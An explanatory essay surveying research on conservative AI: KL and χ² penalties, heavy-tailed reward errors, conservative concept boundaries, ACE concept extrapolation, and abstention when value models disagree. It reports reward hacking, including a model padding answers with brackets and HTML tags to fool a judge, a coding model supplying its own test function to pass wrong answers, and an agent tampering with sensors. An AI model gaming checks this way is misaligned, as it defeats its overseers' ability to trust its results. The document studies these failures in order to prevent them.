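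In practice the KL penalty often helps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics with a small language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the model learned to fool the judge by adding surplus brackets and HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of this, although the paper's own method gave better final results.

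The KL penalty can also prevent learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to cheat by supplying its own test function, which passed incorrect solutions. It did this in 49.8% of its answers under the prompt used in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of its level before this training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some large-scale training in 2025 succeeded without a KL penalty. It also objects that restricting optimization to a smaller set of policies does not correct the flaws in the proxy being optimized.

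### Rare errors of enormous size

Divergence is an average, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting it can fail to limit the proxy score. They treated the proxy score as an answer's true value plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. They proved that if the reference policy's answers have heavy-tailed scores, then for any target score, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however low, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

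Suppose the reference policy occasionally produces an answer that the reward model scores far too highly, and a new policy produces that answer more often.

| Size of the error | Frequency under the reference policy | Frequency under the new policy | Rise in average score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | About 10 | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | 0.00015 nats |

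The larger the error, the less often the new policy has to exploit it and the smaller the penalty. In this example an error's frequency falls with the square of its size, so the errors are heavy-tailed. If the frequency fell exponentially, the penalty for the same rise in score would be about 10 nats in both rows.

In the paper, "catastrophic" means that the score rises without limit while the true value is no better than the reference policy's. Actual harm would depend on what the overrated answers do. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

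They then examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. Outputting the most effective string 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is good evidence that neither model had heavy tails, but the researchers doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and later reward models could have heavier tails.

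Capping the reward prevents this failure. Another remedy is to replace KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proved that limiting this divergence rules out unbounded scores for a class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### Imitators in new situations

So far, the developers have known the reference policy's probabilities. They don't know how likely careful people are to take each action, so they have to use a model trained to predict people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 0.001 because the training data doesn't rule it out. A policy that matches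 the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the record, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts whatever actions earn nearly the highest possible reward. The two hypotheses fit the record equally well because the event isn't in it. They resemble the value functions A and B on the number line in this respect.

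The second program is longer only by the code needed to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for a plan. If this took just 20 bits, the predictor would give the second program at least a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent could then wait for the event and switch to maximizing reward while diverging from the predictor by a total of only about 20 bits, or 14 nats. Real code would be longer and would raise this total, but the total wouldn't keep growing as the agent ran.

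More training data helps very little. As the data grows, simple events that it doesn't contain become scarcer, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens more slowly than any computable rate. The theorem's predictor is an idealization that no computer can run. The danger also depends on the agent being able to find a near-optimal plan and on that plan being bad.

To see whether real models behave similarly, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent earned between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded, and its total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was limited. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Most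 of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a transcript contains several silences.

| Allowance | Judge preferred the trained teacher | Judge preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats | 11.3% | 88.7% |

GPT-3.5 was the judge. An allowance of 10 nats permits behaviour that the reference policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent after a student said "I didn't want to bother you." The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small allowance can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour, but it doesn't test the theorem's more alarming claim about near-optimal plans.

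Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the people gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. As long as an accurate model of the people is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the people, but nobody yet has a practical way to build it.

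### Penalizing the states an agent visits

An agent that acts many times can reach an unfamiliar state through a series of nearly normal actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

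They therefore compare policies by how much time each spends in every combination of state and action, with later steps counting less. They measure the difference by χ² divergence, which is the average ratio of the new frequency to the old, minus 1. Because KL averages the logarithms of these ratios, χ² penalizes large increases much more heavily than KL does.

Their theorem applies if the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters, and the new policy enters no others. Measuring gains in standard deviations, it guarantees that

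true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

When r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the lower limit is −0.125, which doesn't rule out a loss. The paper also proves that almost all penalties based only on actions cannot give this kind of guarantee.

The figures below are the true reward in each simulation, with each penalty at its best weight. Higher is better, and the glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

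| | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In the glucose and pandemic simulations, penalizing actions prevented disaster but gave no real improvement on the reference policy. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

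This method comes closer than the others to keeping an agent inside the settled range. On the number line, if the reference policy never goes past 1, the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the agent goes past 1, so designers don't have to know where the range ends. In the real world no state recurs exactly, so the method depends on a trained network's estimate of which states are typical of the reference policy. That estimate may be unreliable in unfamiliar states.

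Penalizing the states an agent visits can block good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a real improvement raises the proxy by 2 and has a divergence of 1, while a way of cheating raises it by 10 and has a divergence of 2. The improvement beats the reference policy only if the penalty's weight is below 2, and beats the cheating only if the weight is above 8, so no weight works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether a workable weight existed in small gridworlds, using ten training runs for each. With KL divergence as the measure and one way of choosing actions, such a weight existed in every run of one test and in no run of the other three.

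### Ordinary actions, strange results

People copy files all the time, but suppose a file contained a working copy of somebody's mind. An AI that duplicated it would be doing what the records predict, so a penalty on its actions would be close to zero. Yet the world might then contain another person, and the admissible value functions differ on what that is worth. Even billions of copied files in the records would provide no guidance about this one. A penalty on states would help only if it distinguished a file containing a mind from other large files.

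An AI that imitated people perfectly would do somewhat better, since a careful person might stop before pressing the key. But if people's values about copied minds are unsettled, that person might just as easily press it, and the AI would do the same.

Keeping outcomes familiar can also require unfamiliar behaviour. Like a low-impact AI, an AI limited to what people have done before would not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, because nobody has done that.

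## How can an AI be made to use a concept only where it clearly applies?

Designers can also restrict an AI through the concepts in its instructions. An AI told to make medicine needs to tell medicines from everything else, and it usually learns to do this from examples. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* describes a concept in machine learning as a rule that includes some examples and excludes others. Many rules fit the same examples but classify new cases differently. An ordinary learner tends to choose the simplest rule that fits. A learner with a conservative concept boundary chooses a rule that is still fairly simple but accepts as few things as possible.

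*Conservative concept boundary*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with numbers. Someone has a concept in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of it, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit these answers.

| Rule | 7 | 9 | 21 | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Yes | Yes | Yes | No limit |
| Odd from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
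| Prime from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | No | No | 4 |

"Odd" is the simplest, but it also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples in other ways. The list of four numbers is the narrowest, but it isn't simple and never applies to anything new. "Prime from 3 to 19" is a compromise that accepts three new numbers, 7, 11 and 17.

A commenter suggested that this amounts to penalizing false positives, the things a rule wrongly accepts, 100 times as heavily as false negatives, with a further penalty for complexity. But every rule in the table classifies all seven labelled numbers correctly, so both error penalties are zero and can't distinguish between rules that differ only on unlabelled numbers. That leaves the complexity penalty, which selects "odd", the broadest rule.

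Narrow rules have some statistical support. *The Number Game & the Size Principle* explains that if the examples are a random sample of a concept's instances, a rule that accepts |h| things gives n examples a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ. "Odd from 1 to 99" accepts 50 numbers and "prime from 3 to 19" accepts 7, so the four positive examples favour the prime rule by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum found that as examples accumulate, the smallest rules that fit them rapidly become more likely. However, this reasoning doesn't extend to very unfamiliar cases. Every example of a person comes from a world without copied minds, so the absence of copied minds from the examples is not evidence that the concept excludes them.

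### Version spaces

Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* defines a *version space* as the set of all rules a learner can represent that fit the examples. In its main example, a program learns on which days someone enjoys a water sport. Six attributes describe each day, and for each attribute a rule either requires a particular value or accepts any value. The lecture notes *Concept Learning* give a total of 973 possible rules, six of which fit four labelled days. The narrowest requires sun, warmth and a strong wind, and the other five each drop one or two of these requirements.

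| New day | Rules that say yes | Rules that say no |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, warm, strong wind | 6 | 0 |
| Rainy, cold, light wind | 0 | 6 |
| Sunny, warm, light wind | 3 | 3 |
| Sunny, cold, strong wind | 2 | 4 |

If all six rules agree, their answer must be correct, provided the examples contain no errors and the right rule was among the 973. If they disagree, the examples don't settle the case, and a learner can answer "don't know". In the number example, 7 is clear and 9 and 21 are open, as long as the learner can't represent the list of four numbers.

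Here the narrowest rule accepts a day only if all the others do, so a conservative boundary accepts only the days that every surviving rule accepts. A settled comparison is defined similarly, with value functions in place of rules. But one more labelled day could eliminate some of the six rules, whereas no further evidence would eliminate an admissible value function.

The learner also has to exclude some rules from the start. Suppose it could represent every possible set of numbers from 1 to 100. For any number without a label, half of the rules that fit the labeled examples would accept it and half would reject it, so the learner could recognize only the examples it had already seen. Mitchell concludes that a learner can generalize only if it is biased. Requiring rules to be simple supplies this bias, and without it a conservative AI could only make copies of the examples it was given.

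### The burrito problem

In Arbital's main example, someone asks a powerful AI for a burrito, which must be real and safe to eat. The AI's designers show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't exclude poison, because none of the ten items contained any. The designers could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still use ricin, and if they added ricin, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would stay close to the five burritos, which all happened to be harmless, so the hope is that it would exclude poisonous ones without the designers having to think of every poison.

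The AI has to compare burritos rather than pictures of burritos, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one to a camera, and a rule about images would accept both. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the concept's boundary around the causes of the images, as the AI models them. An early alignment proposal was to train an AI on examples of smiling faces. Even if the AI applies its rule to objects in the world rather than images, a simple rule could lead it to fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces. A conservative rule might accept only smiles on the faces of humans who are experiencing pleasure.

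*Conservative planning* applies the same idea to methods. An AI asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, rather than build nanomachines to assemble it. This can also back up an impact penalty. If the penalty has a loophole and the AI plans to turn all matter within reach into pink cars, some steps, such as taking stars apart, will be unlike anything people do to make cars, so conservative planning could still rule out the plan.

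Conservative planning can't correct a badly chosen goal. In Arbital's example, a conservative AI that has to produce smiles might give people heroin, because heroin is an existing drug. The article presents this outcome as closer to what people want than molecular smiley faces, but not as a solution.

Sometimes the unusual plan is better, such as when synthesizing a burrito would have fewer side effects than any other way of making one. The AI could then flag the unusual step and ask a user to check it before going ahead. This lets the user concentrate on that step and still allows the AI to do something new. It works well if the user can judge the step, as a chemist could with a synthetic burrito. It doesn't work well for copied minds, because people would give conflicting feedback about them.

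### What can go wrong inside the boundary

A system can narrow a concept only by using features it represents. The water-sport program accepts every sunny, warm, windy day, even if the water is full of sewage, because none of its attributes records pollution.

Adding more features creates the opposite problem, since every new thing is unprecedented in some way. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, AXRP host Daniel Filan points out that almost every day, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer than it has ever been. Nobody thinks this changes what counts as a burrito. Switching off everyone's consciousness would also be new, but it would matter enormously. Armstrong, who co-wrote the low-impact proposal, agrees that people use human judgment to tell these cases apart. Designers therefore face the same problem in choosing features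 as in choosing what a low-impact AI should measure.

Strong optimization causes another problem, as in the example of the trade that crashes the market. If the cheapest burrito inside the boundary is dangerous, an AI that minimizes cost will make that one. Arbital considers treating something as unconservative if it is the only thing inside the boundary with a special property the AI is looking for. However, anything the AI plans is special at least because the AI planned it, so it's unclear how to stop this test from excluding everything.

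### Christiano's objection

In a comment on the burrito problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) felt hopeless about relying on an AI to extend the concept of a burrito to new cases in the way its designers intended. He contrasted this with a situation where designers have a process they can run to identify burritos, and a burrito is whatever that process would accept given enough time. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about what the process would accept. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, an AI rewarded by the process will learn it anyway, because making definite burritos earns high reward, so designers wouldn't need a separate method for drawing conservative boundaries.

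Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal test that would detect every poison. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the AI couldn't take over or fool with a poison unknown to its builders. Christiano answered that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If the designers check only 1% of burritos, the judge can use 50 times as much computation per check as the AI uses per burrito, and checking increases total computation by only half. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the AI would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain.

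His distinction is useful because it separates mistakes about a test from the lack of a test. If a good enough burrito test exists, his argument is strong, and conservatism is mainly a way to learn the test's results safely. But no comparable test exists for whether a copied mind is a person. A panel of people could vote, but if the admissible value functions conflict, more time needn't lead the panel to a verdict that counts as a discovery under any of them.

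### "Person", "consent" and "flourishing"

For value words, whether a narrow concept is cautious depends on the rule that uses it. If an AI surgeon may operate only on patients who consent, a narrow concept of consent is cautious because it would cover informed adults who had time to think and exclude a patient whom an extremely persuasive AI had talked into the operation. But if an AI must not harm persons, a narrow concept of a person is dangerous. All known persons are biological humans, so a narrow concept would exclude copied minds and let the AI delete them.

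The cautious approach is to use the narrowest surviving rule for permissions and the widest for prohibitions. An AI that did this wouldn't create copied minds to add persons to the world, and it wouldn't delete any copied minds that already existed.

"Flourishing" is harder because it comes in degrees and an AI might try to maximize it. A narrow rule might accept only lives similar to those people already agree are going well. It would probably exclude a healthy life of 150 years, since nobody has had one, and the AI could still search for the most extreme life the rule allowed.

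In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans are clearly divided from everything else. Embryos are a less clear case, and people fight about them bitterly. Deciding who has human rights would also have been more complicated if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. One response he mentions is to draw the boundary widely, and another is to avoid creating the difficult cases. Keeping the world familiar in this way also keeps concepts clear. For example, if nobody makes copied minds, people who disagree about whether a copy would be a person can keep using the word "person" without trouble.

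### Extending the concept

Armstrong's own research takes a different approach. He calls it "model splintering" when the features behind a concept or goal stop fitting the world, and he calls extending the concept to the new situation "concept extrapolation." Physicists did this with mass when relativity replaced Newton's theory. He also gives a moral example, the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Sometimes an old concept has several successors, as when "temperature" led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels.

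Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, developed a method called ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It generates several rules that fit the labelled examples but disagree about new cases, in effect searching the version space for different members. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of ACE on the video game of the same name. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test, the coin could be anywhere.

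The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". One version then pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at an image illustrating each goal and picked the correct one.

| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
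| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

When the coin was visible behind them, the standard agent would jump against the right-hand wall, whereas the ACE agent went back for the coin. The paper's full title is too strong in claiming to solve this kind of failure, since the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper also gives no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it's hard to tell how much better an agent could have done.

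The 2023 paper described ACE only as proprietary. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explained how a version for classifying images and text works. Two classifiers learn from the same labelled examples and then process new, unlabelled ones. The designers set a minimum for how often the two concepts give different labels. With a minimum of 50% and 64 new images, the method finds the 32 on which the classifiers are most likely to disagree and trains them to disagree more confidently on those, but not on the rest.

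Two earlier methods make stronger assumptions. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), rewards the classifiers for disagreeing on every new example. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) introduced DivDis, which makes the classifiers' answers statistically independent. If each concept applies to half of the new examples, independent classifiers will disagree on half of them.

One test used photographs of land birds and waterbirds, most of them shown in training against the expected background. The labels gave only the type of bird, but the aim was for one classifier to learn birds and the other backgrounds. The last column gives the accuracy on birds for the hardest combination of bird and background.

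| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Hardest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 10% minimum | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50% minimum | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The minimum matters a great deal. Across six other datasets, the version with a 50% minimum did badly when the concepts differed in fewer than 50% of cases. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the right minimum from unlabelled data, but describe their threshold as somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the classifiers can learn to disagree about unrelated features.

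They tried ACE on a problem closer to AI safety, in which sensors report that a diamond is still in a vault, but an agent may have tampered with the sensors. The best method for telling real reports from faked ones scored 0.985, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ACE scored slightly lower, within about 0.01, without using any readings from the untrusted cases. On a second test, with generated stories, the best method scored 0.961 and ACE again scored lower.

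These tests all have right answers. The coin is the goal, and the diamond is either there or not, so a little human feedback is enough to select the right rule. If an AI presented two concepts of a person, one that included copied minds and one that didn't, a human choosing between them might be deciding what counts as a person rather than identifying a correct answer. Armstrong accepts that human values have no true essence, and aims to extend them in a way that is adequate and that people would survive.

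When several extensions remain, he suggests combining them so that each has diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. People disagree about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of their answers lead to a world with both art and people.

In the number-line example, where the AI stops can depend on how the value functions are combined. Beyond 1, value function A gives outcome x a score of x and B gives it 2 − x. Their average is 1 at every point from 1 to 3, so an AI that maximized the average, as one CoinRun agent did, would be indifferent between stopping at 1 and going to 3, which B ranks below the present. The sum of the logarithms, log x + log(2 − x), is highest at 1, where the settled range ends. But this peak depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 1 to all of B's scores leaves its rankings unchanged but moves the peak to 1.5, which B ranks below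 1. Armstrong calls such combinations a placeholder rather than a full method, and says they don't really work for values that are directly opposed.

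## When should an AI decline to act because its models of human values disagree?

Armstrong's combinations let an AI act even when its candidate goals conflict, whereas an AI that uses abstention treats the conflict as a reason not to act. Its designers build several models of human values, and the AI scores each plan with every model. If the scores pass a test of agreement, it carries out the plan. Otherwise it takes a default action, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Abstention relies on several models of one person's values giving incompatible answers in very unfamiliar situations, which a reader described in a summary of Steiner's *Goodhart* post.

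Because the test is agreement and not familiarity, the AI may produce a new cure for a disease if every model approves of it.

### Three tests of agreement

Suppose an AI has to decide what a town should do with an empty plot of land, and it has three models of what the residents value. The default is to leave the plot empty, which every model scores at 2. A score below 0 means that the model counts a plan as unacceptable. The designers could choose any of these triggers for falling back:

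- The spread trigger fires if a plan's highest and lowest scores differ by more than 4.
- The objection trigger fires if any model scores the plan below 0.
- The default trigger fires if any model ranks the plan below the default.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Spread trigger | Objection trigger | Default trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 5 | 4 | 4 | Act | Act | Act |
| Stadium | 9 | 3 | 4 | Fall back | Act | Act |
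| Car park | 1 | 1 | 1 | Act | Act | Fall back |
| Waste dump | −3 | −3 | −3 | Act | Fall back | Fall back |
| Casino | 7 | 5 | −2 | Fall back | Fall back | Fall back |

The spread trigger blocks the stadium, although all three models rank it above the empty plot, and allows the waste dump, because all three give it similarly terrible scores. Designers who use this trigger must also require a plan to score well. The objection trigger allows the car park, although every model ranks it below the empty plot.

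The default trigger comes closest to the idea of a settled comparison. If the three models were all the admissible value functions, it would allow only settled improvements on the default, apart from ties. But it doesn't determine which improvement to choose. It allows both the clinic and the stadium, and model 1 ranks the stadium higher while model 2 ranks the clinic higher.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions methods closely related to all three triggers as ways for an AI to be careful about an uncertain reward. The AI can look for actions whose reward varies little between candidate reward functions, maximize the worst-case reward, or compare rewards with a baseline.

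### Chow's reject rule

Statisticians have a precise answer to a simpler question, which is when a machine should decline to classify something. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule. A wrong answer costs 1 and, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) explains, declining to answer costs c. For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule in terms of p, the probability that the right answer is yes:

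- answer yes if p > 1 − c;
- answer no if p < c;
- decline if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c.

Suppose c is 0.2 and p is 0.7. Answering yes would be wrong 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.3. Declining has a loss of 0.2, so the machine should decline. If c is above 0.5, the machine should never decline, because a coin flip has an expected loss of 0.5.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimates of p contain errors. Value models raise a more basic difficulty, because approval from seven out of ten models doesn't give a plan a 70% chance of being good. That proportion depends on which models the designers chose to build. There may also be no fact about whether the plan is good, in which case p would not be the probability of anything.

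### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act on humanity's behalf where these wishes agree, and hold back where they are spread or muddled. Wishes are spread when the AI can't predict which of many things a person would end up wanting, and muddled when the person's own wishes conflict. Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to block an action more easily than agreement could authorize one, though he didn't require everyone to agree.

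Working out what people would want if they knew more removes some disagreements. If parents oppose a vaccine only because of a false rumour about its side effects, they might agree with their neighbours once they learned the truth. But people who disagree about copied minds might already know all the facts, so more knowledge might not bring them to agree. The essay describes what the AI should work out but gives no practical way to do it.

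### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues built a small working system of this kind. A designer writes a reward function for a robot with a particular training map in mind. The robot treats that function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. Any other reward function that would have led to equally good behaviour on the training map is just as plausible.

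In their main example, a robot encounters lava after training on a map that had only dirt, grass and a target. The map therefore gives no information about how much reward lava should carry. Suppose the robot considers rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing the lava, and each step subtracts 1 from the total reward. The route through the lava takes 4 steps, and the route around it takes 8.

| Route | Lava reward −10 | Lava reward 0 | Lava reward +10 | Average | Worst case |
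|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around the lava | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Being uncertain about the reward doesn't make a robot cautious by itself. A robot that maximizes the average reward across the possibilities it considers still goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot maximize the worst-case reward instead, so it goes around.

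They tested this on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a sensor that identified each type of ground. In a harder version, it had only 50 numerical readings for each square and no label for lava. It still did about as well when the designer had defined the reward directly on those readings, but it did worse when the reward was defined on the output of a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had the harder task of finding weighted sums of the readings that matched behaviour based on those labels.

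The worst case also depends on which outcome is scored as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a choice between two actions where every candidate function scores the second action at 0. A robot that maximizes the worst case then takes the second action unless every function prefers the first, which is the default trigger with the second action as the default. They tried several reference points, including the robot's starting state, and the average features of its behaviour in training worked best. They think this was because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right reference point to vary.

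The robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, because neither appeared in training. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. This would work well for lava and gold, because the designer knows which one is good.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealized agent that can hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human. The agent's models predict events and rewards, so they differ about the world and not about values. The agent considers its most probable models, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It hands the decision to the mentor if even this policy has a worst-case reward of 0, or if the mentor seems likely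 to do better by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's models of the world include the true one, then in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards 0. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. The designers don't have to describe the event, but the agent's models must be able to detect it.

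The proof pairs the true model with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models fit the record equally well because the event isn't in it. If the agent keeps the twin among its models, causing the event has a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. Cohen and Bengio's later theorem about imitators uses a similar pair of hypotheses, but in that theorem the second hypothesis makes the imitator dangerous.

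The probability that the agent never causes the event is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(k × w),

where w is the weight the agent gives the true model at the start and k is the twin's weight as a fraction of that. If k × w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 guarantees a probability of at least 99%, but a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing. The agent must therefore take very improbable models seriously if the true model starts with little weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model gains weight. Nobody could run the agent in a complex world, because it would take too much computation.

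The agent can still improve on its mentor. If a mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But the theorem covers good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. The first eradication of a disease is unprecedented, so an agent pessimistic enough to rule it out would leave the decision to the mentor.

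### How well do language models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but omits her weight. A model could pass by expressing doubt, asking for more information or pointing out the problem.

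Two of the models were versions of others on the list with extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model with reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model with reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

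Reasoning training made both models more accurate and much less likely to abstain. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this comes from training that rewards definite answers. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

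*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar gap in reasoning models, which often failed to abstain from unsolvable problems even though they internally represented whether a problem was solvable. If this is common, designers shouldn't rely on the acting model to stop itself. A separate program could compare the scores of several value models and block the action when they disagree, whatever the acting model wrote.

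These tests mostly measure how models handle missing facts, such as the dog's weight. Three of the datasets in AbstentionBench come closer to unsettled values. MoralChoice includes moral dilemmas with no generally accepted answer, and the other two contain controversial and subjective questions. Kirichenko and colleagues report that subjective questions were among the difficult ones even for the model that abstained best. But a model passes if it presents several points of view, so these datasets test whether a chatbot will acknowledge that people disagree. They don't test whether an AI would refrain from carrying out a plan, or whether the question has an answer that some people have missed.

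### Models that agree by mistake

Every trigger fails if all the models overrate the same bad plan. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a harmful plan. All five overrate it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if the errors all have the same cause. Models that share training data and methods probably share many errors. The ten reward models described earlier disagreed with one another, but they might still all repeat a mistake in the data they learned from.

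The same thing can happen when no model has made a mistake. On the number line, if the set of models contains only value function A and two slight variations on it, they would all favor going to 3. Function B, which is just as admissible but was left out of the set, ranks 3 below the present. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method works only if the candidate reward functions include a reasonable approximation to the true one.

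Methods like ACE might help designers find both A and B, but if the resulting models disagreed about irrelevant features, the AI would abstain for no good reason.

### Thresholds and vetoes

A rule that tells the AI to decline when its models' scores differ too much needs a threshold, and nothing about human values determines what that threshold should be. Suppose outcomes are points on a number line, and models A and B give identical scores up to 1, but differ by 2x − 2 at any point x beyond it. With a threshold of 0.5, the AI can go as far as 1.25, even though the settled range ends at 1.

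The result also depends on the scales, as with Armstrong's logarithms. If the designers add 1 to all of B's scores, the two functions differ by 1 everywhere in the settled range and agree at 1.5. The same threshold would then block every outcome from 0 to 1 and allow those from 1.25 to 1.75. Designers can fix this by measuring each score relative to the default. But doubling B's scores would still change the spread without changing any ranking.

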